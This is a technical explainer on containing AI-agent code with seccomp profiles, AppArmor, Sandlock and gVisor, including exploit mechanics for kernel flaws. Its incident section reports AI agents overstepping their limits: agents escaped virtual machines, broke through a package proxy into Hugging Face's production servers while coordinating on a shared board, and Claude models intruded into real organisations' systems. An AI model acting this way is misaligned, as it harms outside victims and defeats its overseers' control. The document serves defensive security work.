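The engineer counts three escapes, but the first attempt crashed the host machine before the agent had read the target file. After he installed Debian's latest kernel update, the agent escaped through two known flaws that Debian had not yet fixed in a networking library. He then built the newest versions of QEMU and the library himself. The agent escaped again after about 12 hours of work, using three previously unknown flaws and a fourth whose fix had not reached Debian's kernel.

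This goes beyond the first round of SandboxEscapeBench, in which every escape used a flaw that was already public, but it was one informal test on one computer. The engineer had turned off the kernel's protections against hardware flaws, although the agent's final method did not depend on that. The agent program also started on the host machine and logged in to the virtual machine from there, so the evidence against a shortcut is the engineer's own review of the exploit. The test does show that an ordinary virtual machine with many features may fail to contain such a model.

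The same model attacked Firecracker, a simpler program that runs microVMs (small virtual machines with few features), and crashed the host machine but did not escape. Trail of Bits warns that the model might have escaped with more time. The result suggests that removing features makes escape harder, but an agent can still stop other work on the machine by crashing it.

Edera, a company that sells microVMs for Kubernetes, tested its product on all 18 SandboxEscapeBench scenarios. Edera's *Container Escape Benchmark* reports that the product blocked 16 and reduced the effect of another. The remaining scenario gave access to the host machine's files because the test had mounted them inside the microVM. Edera still advertises "zero escapes" because it regards the mount as the operator's mistake. Operators do make this mistake, and SandboxEscapeBench counts it as an escape.

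Edera ran 14 of the scenarios and assessed the other four without running them. Some of the kernel attacks failed because its microVMs use a recent kernel without the old flaws, so they would also fail on a patched container host. In a better test of the boundary, Edera gave Claude Opus 4.6 the product's documentation and root access inside a microVM. The model searched for days and found no way out. This is encouraging, but the vendor ran the test itself, and Mythos Preview had clearly outperformed Opus 4.6 on the benchmark.

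None of these tests includes gVisor, so they offer no direct evidence about how well it would contain the same models.

Edera quotes SandboxEscapeBench's researchers as saying that correctly configured, up-to-date containers are appropriate for current models. Their revised paper more cautiously recommends treating "plain Docker isolation" as insufficient by default. The change is reasonable given Mythos Preview's results, although those results come from containers with known weaknesses.

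### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

Agents have also escaped without being asked to. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models' hacking skills on ExploitGym, with some of its usual safeguards turned off. The agents ran in containers without direct internet access but got out through an internal package service, the proxy mentioned earlier. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, because they inferred that it might hold solutions to their tasks.

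GitLab describes an agent that escaped within an hour. OpenAI's technical report, published later in August, shows that the problem started much earlier. In May, agents in training runs were leaving notes for one another on the package service, and on 26 May some exploited a flaw in the service to reach the internet. In late June, agents gained administrator rights over it. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the on-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue.

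The service failed under the agents' heavy use on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, blocked the flaws it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the internet again by exploiting another unknown flaw in the same service. They then exploited flaws in Hugging Face's systems, together with login details that its users had accidentally published. By 13 July, they had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

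The agents reached Hugging Face through a service that the sandbox was allowed to contact and that failed to contain them. A stricter seccomp profile or a separate kernel for each agent would have left this route open, because the sandbox permitted network requests to the service.

On 9 July, two of the agents also separately gained root access to the virtual machines that contained their sandboxes. OpenAI's network controls still blocked the second agent from the internet until it went through the package service. On 19 July, agents used a recently published kernel flaw to escape one of the package service's containers and take control of its host machine. That escape was not part of the attack on Hugging Face, but it shows that agents outside a benchmark can find a suitable public exploit and adapt it to the machine they are on.

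In response to both kinds of failure, OpenAI required a microVM for every workload in the affected research environment. It also initially blocked all outgoing connections from those workloads and later removed the package service from the environment.

The service had also connected sandboxes that were supposed to be separate. METR and Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents coordinated the attack through a shared message board. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) puts the number of agents at about 1,200. A run_python service that starts a fresh container for every script could have the same weakness if all its containers can write to one package cache.

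For the outside investigation, three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company asked them to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July. Their work therefore does not independently confirm OpenAI's account of the earlier warnings or of the kernel escape on 19 July.

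OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor its models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But the alert of 27 June also reached staff in time, and they let the evaluation continue, so another alert would have helped only if someone had stopped the agents.

### Anthropic's three cases

After the incident at OpenAI, Anthropic searched its own evaluation records and published its findings on 30 July. News Anyway reports that the company reviewed more than 141,000 tests and found three cases, the earliest from April, in which Claude models accessed real organisations' systems without permission.

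In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional organisation, but the fictional domain name apparently matched a real one. The model obtained login details and accessed a production database. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 published a Python package that it had designed for a target system to install automatically. As News Anyway describes them, these attacks reached real systems over a network and did not depend on a flaw in a container or kernel. A stronger container with the same network access would not have prevented them.

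Three cases in 141,000 tests is a low rate, but many of the tests may have given the model no opportunity to reach a real system, so the rate does not show how often a model would take such an opportunity. Two of the three organisations did not know about the intrusions until Anthropic contacted them, so the victims could not be relied on to report them.

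## What does a seccomp profile block, and what does it miss?

A script can exploit a kernel flaw only if it can reach the faulty code, and it reaches most of the kernel through system calls. A script that adds up sales figures needs only a fraction of these calls. A seccomp profile blocks the calls that the container doesn't need, so the script can't use them to reach kernel flaws. The hardened run_python command already gets some of this protection because Docker applies its default seccomp profile unless an option turns it off.

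### How the kernel applies a filter

The operator or Docker supplies the profile as a JSON file. When a container starts, runc translates the file into a small filter program in BPF, a simple instruction set that developers first used for selecting network packets. The kernel attaches this filter to the container's process before the server's own code runs. Each system call then goes through the same steps:

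1. The process puts the number of the system call and up to six arguments into the processor's registers, and switches to the kernel.
2. Before carrying out the call, the kernel runs the filter on these values. The filter also receives a code for the processor architecture, which shows whether the program used the 32-bit or the 64-bit interface.
3. The filter returns a verdict. It can allow the call, make it fail with a chosen error, kill the process, record the call in a log, or refer the decision to another program.
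4. The kernel acts on the verdict.

When a script tries to create an AF_ALG socket, the type that Copy Fail exploits, it makes a system call with the number for socket creation and a first argument of 38, which identifies the AF_ALG family. If the filter has a rule matching those two values, the call fails, Python reports an error, and the faulty cryptographic code never runs.

The architecture code matters because the 64-bit and 32-bit interfaces number their system calls differently. Call 41 creates a socket in the 64-bit interface but duplicates a file handle in the 32-bit one. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* describes filtering on the call number without checking the architecture as the biggest pitfall of the system.

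Child processes inherit the filter, so it covers every script that run_python starts. A process can add filters to itself but cannot remove them. If several filters return different actions for the same system call, the kernel applies the strictest one.

### Why a filter cannot read a file name

A file path is too long for a register, so a program leaves it in memory and passes the kernel a pointer, which is the address where the path begins. The filter receives the address but cannot read the memory there.

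The kernel's developers kept seccomp filters from reading file paths to prevent a race. If a filter could read the path, a script could ask to open a harmless file, and a second thread of the script could replace the path in memory while the filter was approving the request. The kernel would then open a file that the filter had never checked. Register values don't have this problem, because the kernel has its own copy of them.

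A seccomp profile can't check which file or socket a program names, because the path is stored in the program's memory, where the filter can't read it. The profile can stop a script from opening any files, but it can't limit the script to the sales folder. It also can't distinguish Docker's control socket from a harmless local socket. Those restrictions have to come from the container's mounts and the kernel's file permissions. The Linux kernel documentation says that system call filtering "isn't a sandbox" and describes it as a tool for sandbox developers.

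### What Docker's default profile blocks

Docker's default seccomp profile is an allowlist, so it blocks every system call that is not on the list. Docker estimates that this disables about 44 of the 300 or more calls. Docker calls the profile "moderately protective", which is fair, since it has to work for databases, web servers and compilers.

Many of the blocked calls, such as those that load code into the kernel, mount a file system or restart the machine, also require a capability that a default container lacks. For these calls, seccomp is a second barrier, which helps if an operator grants the container a capability it doesn't need.

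The profile adds more protection where the kernel doesn't already require a capability. It blocks io_uring, a fast interface for reading and writing files, because attackers can use flaws in it to break out of containers. It blocks access to the kernel's store of cryptographic keys, which containers would otherwise share because it has no namespaces. It also stops an unprivileged process from creating its own user namespace.

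Blocking user namespaces is probably the profile's most valuable restriction, because some kernel exploits need the administrative rights that these namespaces provide. Datadog Security Labs' *Container security fundamentals part 6* gives the example of CVE-2022-0185, a kernel flaw whose exploit needs the unshare call to create a namespace. Docker's filter blocks that call. The same restriction should stop the usual attack on CVE-2024-1086, the packet-filtering flaw described earlier.

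The profile does not stop an exploit that uses only ordinary system calls, as Dirty COW did. A profile that blocked all of those calls would also stop Python from running.

### When Kubernetes applies a profile

In Kubernetes, a pod's settings can specify one of three seccomp types. According to Kubernetes, `RuntimeDefault` applies the container runtime's default profile, `Localhost` applies a profile file that the administrator has placed on the machine, and `Unconfined` applies no filter. If the `Localhost` file is missing, the container doesn't start, which is safer than starting without a filter.

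A Kubernetes pod that doesn't request a seccomp profile runs unconfined by default. *KEP-2413* describes a setting, SeccompDefault, that gives such pods the `RuntimeDefault` profile instead. The feature is now stable, though seccomp can slow some workloads, according to a Kubernetes changelog note. Administrators still have to enable the setting on each machine, so an operator who moves run_python from Docker to Kubernetes can lose the filter without changing the image. The Restricted policy prevents this by requiring every pod to have a profile.

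Privileged containers always run unconfined, even if the pod requests a seccomp profile. Default profiles may differ between runtimes and their versions, so the restrictions described here for Docker may not apply to a cluster that uses containerd or CRI-O.

### A profile fragment for run_python

The operator of run_python knows more about the workload than Docker does, and can write a tighter profile. The fragment below shows the main kinds of rule for a server that uses the stdio transport and has no network:

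```json
{
  "defaultAction": "SCMP_ACT_ERRNO",
  "defaultErrnoRet": 38,
  "architectures": ["SCMP_ARCH_X86_64"],
  "syscalls": [
    {
      "names": ["read", "write", "openat", "close", "mmap", "execve"],
      "action": "SCMP_ACT_ALLOW"
    },
    {
      "names": ["clone"],
      "action": "SCMP_ACT_ALLOW",
      "args": [
        { "index": 0, "value": 2114060288, "valueTwo": 0,
          "op": "SCMP_CMP_MASKED_EQ" }
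      ]
    },
    {
      "names": ["socket", "socketpair"],
      "action": "SCMP_ACT_ALLOW",
      "args": [{ "index": 0, "value": 1, "op": "SCMP_CMP_EQ" }]
    }
  ]
}
```

The `defaultAction` line makes every unlisted call fail with an error. Killing the process would be stricter, but it could take down the whole server when a library tests whether a feature exists.

The `defaultErrnoRet` line sets the error to number 38, "function not implemented". (AF_ALG is also number 38, by coincidence.) Libraries often respond to this error by trying an older call, whereas "permission denied" may make them fail.

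The `architectures` line allows only 64-bit system calls on Intel and AMD processors. This breaks any 32-bit program in the image, but a Python data-analysis image rarely contains one.

The first `names` line lists calls that Python needs all the time, such as those for reading files and reserving memory. It includes execve, which starts a new program, because the server runs each script as a child process. A working profile would need many more names here.

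The rule for clone lets the server create processes and threads but not namespaces. The large number is a mask with one bit for each of seven kinds of namespace, and the rule allows the call only if none of those bits is set in its flags. A newer call, clone3, keeps the same flags in memory, where the filter can't check them. The profile leaves clone3 out, and when the call fails with a "not implemented" error, the standard C library uses clone instead.

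The last rule allows only sockets of family 1, which connect programs on the same machine. Python's asyncio library uses a pair of them internally. The rule blocks every other family, including AF_ALG. It would probably also have blocked the RxRPC half of Dirty Frag, since RxRPC has its own socket family. A week after Copy Fail became public, Emily (2026) posted a narrower rule on the Openwall mailing list that blocks only AF_ALG. That rule is easier to add to an existing profile, but an operator would need another one for the next vulnerable family.

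An operator can load a custom profile with `--security-opt seccomp=<file>`. The custom profile replaces Docker's default instead of adding to it, so it is safest to start from a copy of the default, remove system calls from its allowlist, and check the copy whenever Docker changes the original.

### Docker's first answer to Copy Fail

Docker's developers had to make such a change within days of Copy Fail's disclosure. On 30 April 2026, the Moby project, which develops the open-source software behind Docker, published a new seccomp profile. According to Moby's *Releases*, the old profile allowed every socket family except AF_VSOCK (number 40), which programs use to communicate with virtual machines. A single rule could not exclude two families, so the developers wrote three, which allow families below 38, family 39 and families above 40. The new profile therefore blocks AF_ALG (number 38)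 and AF_VSOCK by default.

This closed the usual way of creating a socket, but Linux has an older one. Some 32-bit programs use socketcall, a single system call for creating, connecting and closing sockets and for other network operations. Its first argument is the operation's number, and its second is a pointer to the operation's own arguments. A filter can therefore detect an attempt to create a socket, but it can't check the address family, which is in memory the filter can't read.

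Docker points out that any process on a 64-bit Intel or AMD machine can make a 32-bit call, so an attacker does not need a 32-bit program to use this route. The developers could not refuse AF_ALG selectively, so they blocked socketcall altogether. They assumed that few programs still relied on it, because Linux has offered direct socket calls to 32-bit programs since version 4.3.

Docker released both restrictions on 1 May in version 29.4.2. The assumption was wrong, because Go programs compiled for 32-bit Intel processors always use socketcall, as do older versions of the standard C library. The update cut off networking for many 32-bit programs in containers, including the game-server tool SteamCMD and some uses of Wine, which runs Windows software on Linux.

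Docker's *Release notes* (2026) offered affected users a profile that restored socketcall, but warned that containers using that profile could still exploit Copy Fail. The notes also told users not to disable seccomp entirely, which would have removed all its other restrictions.

The block on socketcall also showed that a profile can differ from the filter the kernel enforces. For each rule that allows socket, the library that runc uses to build filters automatically adds a rule that allows socket creation through socketcall. The developers needed an explicit refusal to override that added rule. But runc discards any rule whose action matches the profile's default, so a refusal with the default error would have had no effect. They used a different error code instead. An operator who only read the JSON file would have missed the problem, so it is worth testing from inside a container that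 the kernel refuses a call.

### A check inside the kernel

On 6 May, Docker released version 29.4.3, which restored socketcall and moved the main check to AppArmor and SELinux. Both are Linux security modules, and the kernel checks permission with the active module before creating a socket, whichever system call the program used. By then the kernel has copied the arguments out of the program's memory, so the module receives the actual address family. The AppArmor rule is `deny network alg,`. Docker kept the seccomp rule for direct socket calls as a second barrier.

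How well this works depends on the host. Ubuntu and Debian normally use AppArmor, and Docker loads its AppArmor profile for containers automatically. Fedora and Red Hat Enterprise Linux use SELinux, but Docker's SELinux support is off by default, so Docker applies the SELinux rule only if the administrator has enabled that support in Docker's settings. A host with neither module active still allows AF_ALG through socketcall.

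In January 2017, Docker accepted a change that blocked obsolete socket families in its seccomp profile, as van Stijn (2017) records in *Merge pull request #29076 from justincormack/seccomp-socket-to-them*. The project later withdrew the change because of the same obstacle, socketcall. In *Revert "Block obsolete socket families in the default seccomp profile"*, Cormack's advice for users who wanted the restriction was to block all 32-bit calls, as the run_python fragment does. Docker didn't restore the general restriction until November 2026, when it had an accompanying AppArmor rule.

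| Docker version | Released in 2026 | Change | Problem or gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29.4.2 | 1 May | Seccomp refuses AF_ALG and all of socketcall | Breaks 32-bit programs |
| 29.4.3 | 6 May | Socketcall works again; AppArmor and SELinux refuse AF_ALG | No cover for socketcall on hosts without an active module |
| 29.8.0 | 3 September | AppArmor and SELinux also refuse AF_VSOCK through socketcall | Same gap |
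| 29.10.0 | 16 November | Seccomp and AppArmor refuse obsolete socket families | No SELinux rule listed |

Docker 29.4.3 allowed the socketcall system call again, but Docker's documentation of the default profile still listed it as blocked after that release. The documentation is therefore unreliable on this point.

A seccomp filter checks system calls as the program makes them, so its author has to know every way a program can request an operation they want to block. A Linux security module checks the operation itself, so missing one of those ways matters much less. However, seccomp stops a blocked call before the code that handles it runs, whereas the kernel processes part of a request before the security module checks it. An attacker can still exploit a flaw in that early processing.

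A security module can block an operation only if the kernel calls the module to check it. AppArmor stops Copy Fail by blocking access to the socket. If a script already had the socket, AppArmor's file rules could not stop the four-byte write, because the kernel does not check permissions for that write. Seccomp and the security modules also run in the shared kernel, so an attacker who controls kernel memory can disable them.

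A flaw in the software that starts a container can also leave the container without its seccomp filter. Docker builds images with BuildKit, which lets a project supply its own "frontend", a program that turns the project's build file into steps. Until Docker fixed the flaw in version 29.6.1 in June 2026, a custom frontend could switch off both seccomp and AppArmor for a build container without the user's consent, though limits on capabilities remained. Like the runc flaws of November 2025, it is a greater danger to agents that build strangers' images than to a run_python server.

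### Generating a tighter profile

Docker's default seccomp profile allows about 250 system calls, far more than most programs use. Writing a shorter list by hand is tedious, and a missing call may go unnoticed until a rarely used part of the program fails. Several research teams have therefore tried to generate profiles automatically.

*Confine* (2020) describes a tool that works out which system calls a container's programs could make. An image often contains a whole Linux distribution, most of which never runs, so analysing every program would make the list of permitted calls too long. Ghavamnia, Palit and Benameur explain in *About Confine* that the tool instead runs the container for 60 seconds and notes every program that starts. It then examines the code of those programs and their libraries without running them, and permits every call it finds there. This step covers code that did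 not run during the 60 seconds, such as the handling of rare errors.

The researchers tested *Confine* on 150 public Docker images. For more than half of them, it disabled at least 145 of 326 system calls, about three times as many as Docker's default. According to the paper, the profiles blocked calls needed to exploit 51 known kernel flaws. That total covers all the images together, so a particular container may be protected from fewer. A later version of *Confine* adds a separate, tighter profile for the main program, which increased blocked calls by 25% on average across 27 images. It also restricts the values of some system call arguments.

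*RSDS* (2020) combines code analysis with observation of the running program. Its profiles allowed 69 to 86% fewer calls than Docker's default, leaving fewer than a hundred, and the researchers report that the containers still worked. The two tools' percentages are not directly comparable because the teams used different baselines and images.

Temporal specialisation, another approach from 2020, tightens the restrictions as a program runs. A web server may need to start other programs and open its network port during set-up, but not while it answers requests, so it can add a stricter filter once set-up is complete. An attacker who takes over the server after that can't make the more dangerous calls.

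### Do generated profiles suit agent code?

All of these methods assume the program exists before the profile is built. The run_python image contains the interpreter and its libraries, but a model writes each script after the container has started. Confine would record an idle server for 60 seconds and then analyse the Python interpreter, which can make a very wide range of system calls because Python scripts may need them. If a script later started a program that had not run during the recording, that program's calls might be missing from the profile.

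A seccomp profile generated by analyzing the Python interpreter might do little to stop Copy Fail, whose published exploit is a Python script. The analysis would find the socket call in Python's networking code, so the profile would permit it. Restricting the call's arguments wouldn't solve this, because the script chooses the socket family and no analysis of the interpreter can predict that choice. The profile could therefore be much shorter than Docker's original default and still allow the attack.

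The time-based approach has a similar difficulty, because run_python can never stop starting programs if it is to keep running scripts. However, the server can keep its broader permissions while each child process adds a stricter filter to itself just before the script begins. The script inherits both filters and cannot remove either.

For agents, it makes more sense to base the profile on the task than on the code. For example, the operator might let scripts analyse local files but not open network connections or inspect other processes, and block everything else the task doesn't need. Legitimate scripts will sometimes fail, but this matters less than in a payment service because the model can rewrite them. Before enforcing the profile, the operator can run typical scripts with seccomp's logging action to find system calls that the profile would wrongly block. Logging lets these calls through,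 so this test is suitable only for trusted scripts.

### Sandlock

In *Sandlock*, Wang and Zheng (2026) start from the same difficulty, that agents generate their behaviour as they work. In their example, an agent installs packages, which requires network access, and then runs tests, which shouldn't keep that access. A profile fixed at the start can't apply different rules to the two steps. Their open-source tool, Sandlock, confines each command separately and can tighten the rules while it runs. It needs no container image or root privileges.

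Sandlock divides the work among three mechanisms:

- Landlock, a Linux security module that an ordinary process can use to restrict itself, enforces rules that don't change. These cover which folders the command may read or write and which TCP ports it may use. AppArmor and SELinux policies, by contrast, come from an administrator.
- A seccomp filter refuses calls that Sandlock never allows and that Landlock does not cover.
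- A supervising process outside the sandbox makes the decisions that depend on details of the request. For selected calls, the seccomp filter pauses the script and notifies the supervisor.

Sandlock's supervisor can read the script's memory, so unlike an ordinary seccomp filter, it can check a network address or the arguments of a new program. This brings back a race that the kernel's developers had avoided, in which the data changes after it has been checked. For network connections, Sandlock copies the address once, checks the copy and makes the connection itself using that copy, so later changes to the script's memory have no effect. When a script starts a program, Sandlock first freezes every process that could change the arguments, and refuses the call if it can't freeze them.

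Wang and Zheng warn that blocking a program by name is unsafe, since an attacker can rename it. They use the arguments only as a sign that the work has entered a new phase, after which the supervisor can, for example, withdraw network access.

On the laptop processor used for testing, Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the start of a simple command. In total, the command took about 44 times as long in Docker as in Sandlock. Saving a quarter of a second per command is useful for an agent that runs dozens of short commands a minute. The database Redis ran as fast in Sandlock as without a sandbox, within the margin of error, while in Docker it reached about 76% of that speed.

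The Redis result does not cover Sandlock's more detailed network rules. Landlock enforces port-only policies in the kernel with almost no overhead, but when a policy lists particular hosts, every message passes through the supervisor. In a separate test of short messages, this raised the typical round trip from 20 to 55 microseconds. The delay is negligible compared with a call to a language model, which takes a tenth of a second or more, but it could slow a script that exchanges many small messages with a local database.

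There is less evidence that Sandlock is secure. Wang and Zheng ran ten checks, such as trying to read a forbidden folder or contact an unlisted host, and all ten gave the intended result. The checks show that Sandlock enforces its rules when a program openly tries to break them. Nobody in the study tried to defeat the supervisor, a complicated program that handles data from hostile scripts and runs with the user's permissions.

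An MCP server could keep running normally and start each tool call under Sandlock with its own policy. In run_python, this would separate the scripts from the server, which the single container does not do. Wang and Zheng suggest this use but don't report testing it. They also don't report running Sandlock inside a Docker container, where Docker's seccomp profile might block some of the system calls that the supervisor needs. Sandlock does not start on kernels older than Linux 6.12, which excludes many servers.

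Wang and Zheng say Sandlock is not meant to withstand kernel flaws. Landlock's rules for files and TCP ports would not have stopped Copy Fail, so protection would have depended on whether the seccomp filter blocked every way of opening an AF_ALG socket. They recommend a microVM instead for services that run hostile code from many customers on one machine.

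## How does gVisor keep agent code away from the host kernel?

Seccomp, AppArmor and Landlock limit the requests a script can make to the host machine's kernel, but that kernel still handles the requests they allow. gVisor, an open-source program that Google released in 2018, gives the container a different kernel. It runs as an ordinary process on the host machine and carries out system calls for the programs in the container.

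gVisor takes the place of runc. Its runtime is called runsc, and once it is installed, an operator can use it by adding `--runtime=runsc` to the hardened run_python command. The image and the scripts usually need no changes. To confirm that gVisor is in use, the operator can ask for the kernel version from inside the container. Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, compared five sandbox products and found that gVisor reports "4.19.0-gvisor", while an ordinary container reports the host kernel's own version.

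### The Sentry and how it receives system calls

The main part of gVisor is the Sentry, a new implementation of Linux written in Go. It has its own file system code, memory management, process table and network stack. When a script requests its process ID, for example, the Sentry returns it from its own table without calling the host kernel.

The choice of Go matters because the Linux kernel is written mostly in C, which allows writes past the end of a memory area and errors like the use-after-free behind GhostLock. Go normally prevents both, and the Sentry must not contain any C code. Some of the Sentry's code has to bypass Go's checks, and gVisor's *Security Model* requires developers to keep that code in separate, clearly named files so that reviewers can find it.

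A script's ordinary instructions, such as adding up sales figures, run directly on the processor. gVisor has to take over when the script makes a system call, and gVisor's introduction for security researchers describes two ways of doing this:

- Systrap, the default, uses seccomp to intercept calls. The host kernel interrupts the script at each system call instead of carrying it out, and gVisor passes the request to the Sentry. Systrap doesn't need virtualization hardware, so it works well inside a rented virtual machine.
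- KVM uses the processor's virtualization features to separate the script's memory and catch its calls. There is no second copy of Linux inside, as there would be in a virtual machine. When the host is itself a virtual machine, this method is generally slower than Systrap.

The two methods rely on different code in the host kernel, so their security differs. In July 2026, Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026) reported a flaw in the kernel's KVM code (CVE-2026-53359) that let a virtual machine gain root access to its host. The article does not mention gVisor, and a script in gVisor may be unable to trigger the flaw because it runs at the processor's least privileged level. Operators who choose the KVM method still have to keep that code patched.

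### Reading the sales figures

Suppose a script opens a spreadsheet in the read-only folder that the operator has mounted at /input. With the Gofer, a helper process that manages the container's files, the request goes through these steps:

1. Python makes the system call to open the file. Systrap interrupts it and the Sentry receives the request.
2. The Sentry finds the path among the container's mounts and checks whether the script's user may read it.
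3. The file is on the host machine, so the Sentry asks the Gofer for it. The Gofer runs outside the sandbox with slightly more privileges. It opens the file and sends back a file descriptor, which is a handle to the open file.
4. When the script reads the file, the Sentry reads from that descriptor and copies the data into the script's memory.

The host kernel receives a read request in the last step, but the Sentry sends it and sets its arguments. Many kernel exploits depend on unusual arguments or an unusual sequence of calls, and the script can't send either to the host kernel directly.

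Opening every file through the Gofer slows down programs that open many of them, as Python does when it imports a large library. To reduce this delay, gVisor offers a mode called directfs, which its developers made the default in 2023. It lets the Sentry open files in the container's folders itself, so an attacker who has taken over the Sentry can also open them directly. An operator who expects hostile code can turn directfs off, or go further and have the Gofer do all the reading and writing, though this is slower.

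### Connecting to a package proxy

The hardened command gives run_python no network access, but the operator might later allow it to contact an internal package proxy. When a script then creates a socket, the Sentry creates it in its own network stack, and the host kernel has no matching socket. The Sentry opens the connection and builds the packets itself, then writes them to a virtual network device.

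From there, the host kernel forwards the packets much as it would those from another computer. It applies the host's firewall rules, so an egress allowlist still works. Traffic between programs in the same sandbox never leaves the Sentry.

This arrangement keeps the script away from the host kernel's socket code, but it doesn't make the proxy safer. gVisor would have delivered the requests that OpenAI's agents used to attack their package service. The *Security Model* warns of this kind of attack and notes that a sandbox "is not a substitute for a secure architecture."

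An operator can also choose host networking, in which the Sentry uses the host kernel's network stack. The Sentry then needs permission to create sockets on the host, which removes much of the separation between agent code and the host kernel.

### The restrictions on the Sentry

The Sentry is a large program that handles requests from hostile scripts, so its developers expect attackers to find flaws in it. They design the rest of gVisor as if an attacker had already taken over the Sentry (Voznika, 2020, *Containing a Real Vulnerability*).

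gVisor runs the Sentry as an unprivileged user without capabilities, in namespaces of its own. Its root directory is read-only and contains only /proc. A seccomp filter limits the system calls the Sentry can make and checks their arguments. In the configuration that Voznika describes, the filter prevents the Sentry from starting programs, opening files or creating sockets on the host machine. He argues that a hijacked Sentry would have fewer powers than a program in an ordinary container.

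Seccomp suits the Sentry better than it suits run_python, which runs scripts nobody can predict. The Sentry is a single program whose developers know its code in advance, so they can write one strict filter that applies whatever the script does.

Andronchik and Lokhmakov found in May 2026 that this filter allowed 84 system calls, compared with about 250 in Docker's default profile. It covered all 30 of the Sentry's threads. The Sentry used 33 different calls while the researchers ran a trivial command repeatedly, and 41 while they ran a short data-analysis script. The filter allows about twice as many calls as these workloads needed, although others may need more.

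### What an attacker has to break

To escape from run_python through a kernel flaw, an attacker now needs three things in order:

1. Code running in the sandbox. Run_python provides this by design.
2. A flaw in the Sentry that gives the script control of the Sentry process. Becoming root inside the sandbox is not enough, because the Sentry merely records that the script is root, and the host kernel gives it no extra rights.
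3. A way from the Sentry to the host machine. This could be a flaw in the host kernel that the attacker can reach through the allowed calls, a flaw in the Gofer, or the misuse of something the Sentry already has open.

According to gVisor's introduction, an attacker has to exploit both the Sentry and the host kernel, which share no code. This holds for attacks that use system calls, and it explains why one public exploit for Linux is rarely enough. Other attacks may avoid the Sentry, because the script's instructions run on the real processor. The script may therefore be able to exploit a flaw in the processor, or in the kernel code that responds when the processor interrupts a program. The *Security Model* leaves these flaws to the host kernel and the hardware makers. gVisor also offers little protection against side-channel attacks such as Spectre, in which a program infers secrets from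 the processor's behaviour.

Andronchik and Lokhmakov compared five products by testing which of 14 kernel features, each associated with past exploits, a program could reach from inside the sandbox. gVisor exposed the fewest, with five. A product built on Firecracker exposed seven, and an ordinary container exposed 11.

These counts are hard to compare. A program that reaches a feature in gVisor usually reaches the Sentry's version of it, whereas in an ordinary container it reaches the host kernel's. The gap between five and 11 may therefore understate gVisor's advantage. But the researchers found no seccomp filter on the ordinary container, and a container with Docker's default profile would probably have exposed fewer features. They also didn't try to exploit any of the features, and they warn that a reachable feature isn't necessarily exploitable.

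### A packet-socket flaw from 2020

CVE-2020-14386, a Linux kernel flaw disclosed in 2020, shows how the two barriers are meant to work. The flaw was in the kernel's handling of packet sockets, which let a program send and receive raw network packets. To speed this up, a program can share an area of memory with the kernel and set how much space the kernel leaves before each packet. If that space was large, the kernel miscalculated where to put the packet and could write up to ten bytes outside the shared area. An attacker could choose those bytes and use them to escape from a container.

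The attack requires the capability CAP_NET_RAW. Voznika lists several reasons why it fails in gVisor:

- The Sentry doesn't offer the shared memory feature, so the faulty step has no equivalent.
- gVisor disables raw sockets by default, even for a container with CAP_NET_RAW. An administrator has to enable them separately.
- If the Sentry contained a similar error, Go's checks would probably stop the write.
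- If the write succeeded anyway, the attacker would control only the Sentry, which has no capabilities and can't create the necessary socket on the host.

The Sentry already has one packet socket open to exchange packets with the outside world. An attacker who took over the Sentry could use that socket to send forged packets to the network, which Voznika describes as more exposure than the developers would like.

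The first two reasons are checkable facts about gVisor's features. The last two describe what would happen after a failure that did not occur, so this case does not test the second barrier.

### Copy Fail

On 30 April 2026, the day after the Copy Fail flaw became public, Google reported in its Google Cloud *Security bulletins* that the flaw affected both of its main types of Kubernetes cluster, but not containers that use GKE Sandbox, Google's gVisor service.

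The bulletin does not give the reason, but it follows from gVisor's design. The attack needs an AF_ALG socket in the host kernel and a way to pass a file's cached pages to it. A script in gVisor would have to request both from the Sentry. gVisor passes no system call through to the host, so a script can use a kernel feature only if gVisor's developers have written their own version of it. Even if they added AF_ALG sockets, the encryption would run in the Sentry's Go code, which would not have the host kernel's bug.

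The second barrier should help here too. An attacker who had taken over the Sentry would still need an AF_ALG socket, and the Sentry's filter blocks socket creation unless the operator has enabled host networking.

But gVisor does not give the container a separate copy of the host's files, so data in files the Gofer opens should still come from the shared page cache. If an ordinary container on the same machine used Copy Fail to alter a Python module in a shared image layer, run_python could load the altered module. gVisor would still confine the attacker's code, but that code could falsify the sales total. Operators should therefore use gVisor for every container that runs untrusted code and also patch the host kernel. Google Cloud's *gVisor* gives similar advice about the packet-socket flaw, because each machine in a cluster also runs system containers outside gVisor.

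The bulletins and Google Cloud's *GKE* feed together cover at least nine kernel disclosures between 14 March and 14 May 2026, including Copy Fail, Dirty Frag and Fragnesia. Google lists GKE Sandbox as unaffected by all nine. Autopilot, a managed type of cluster that applies a default seccomp profile, was also safe from all but Copy Fail and CVE-2025-38616 with its default settings. Ordinary hardening therefore stopped seven of these flaws, and gVisor added protection against the other two.

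Google develops gVisor and sells GKE Sandbox, and the bulletins do not describe any tests. However, a working Copy Fail exploit was public when Google published its verdict, so customers could easily have disproved the verdict if it were wrong.

### Flaws in gVisor itself

In 2018, a researcher found a flaw in how the Sentry managed shared memory. The Sentry counted how many parts of the system were using each piece of memory, but a program could make this count too low, causing the Sentry to reuse memory that was still in use. According to justi.cz (2018), an unprivileged program could read and change the memory of other programs in the same sandbox, including those running as root.

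This resembles a use-after-free, which Go is supposed to prevent. Go protects the Sentry's own data, but the Sentry has to manage the memory of sandboxed programs itself, and that code can have bugs. The finder says the flaw did not allow an escape to the host, but a script run through run_python could have used it to take over the server process in the same sandbox.

A similar counting error, CVE-2023-7258, affected the Sentry's record of mounted file systems and has a severity score of 4.8 out of 10. OSV's *CVE-2023-7258* (2024) describes how an attacker with root access and permission to mount file systems inside the sandbox could crash it. Unlike a host kernel crash, a Sentry crash ends only one sandbox.

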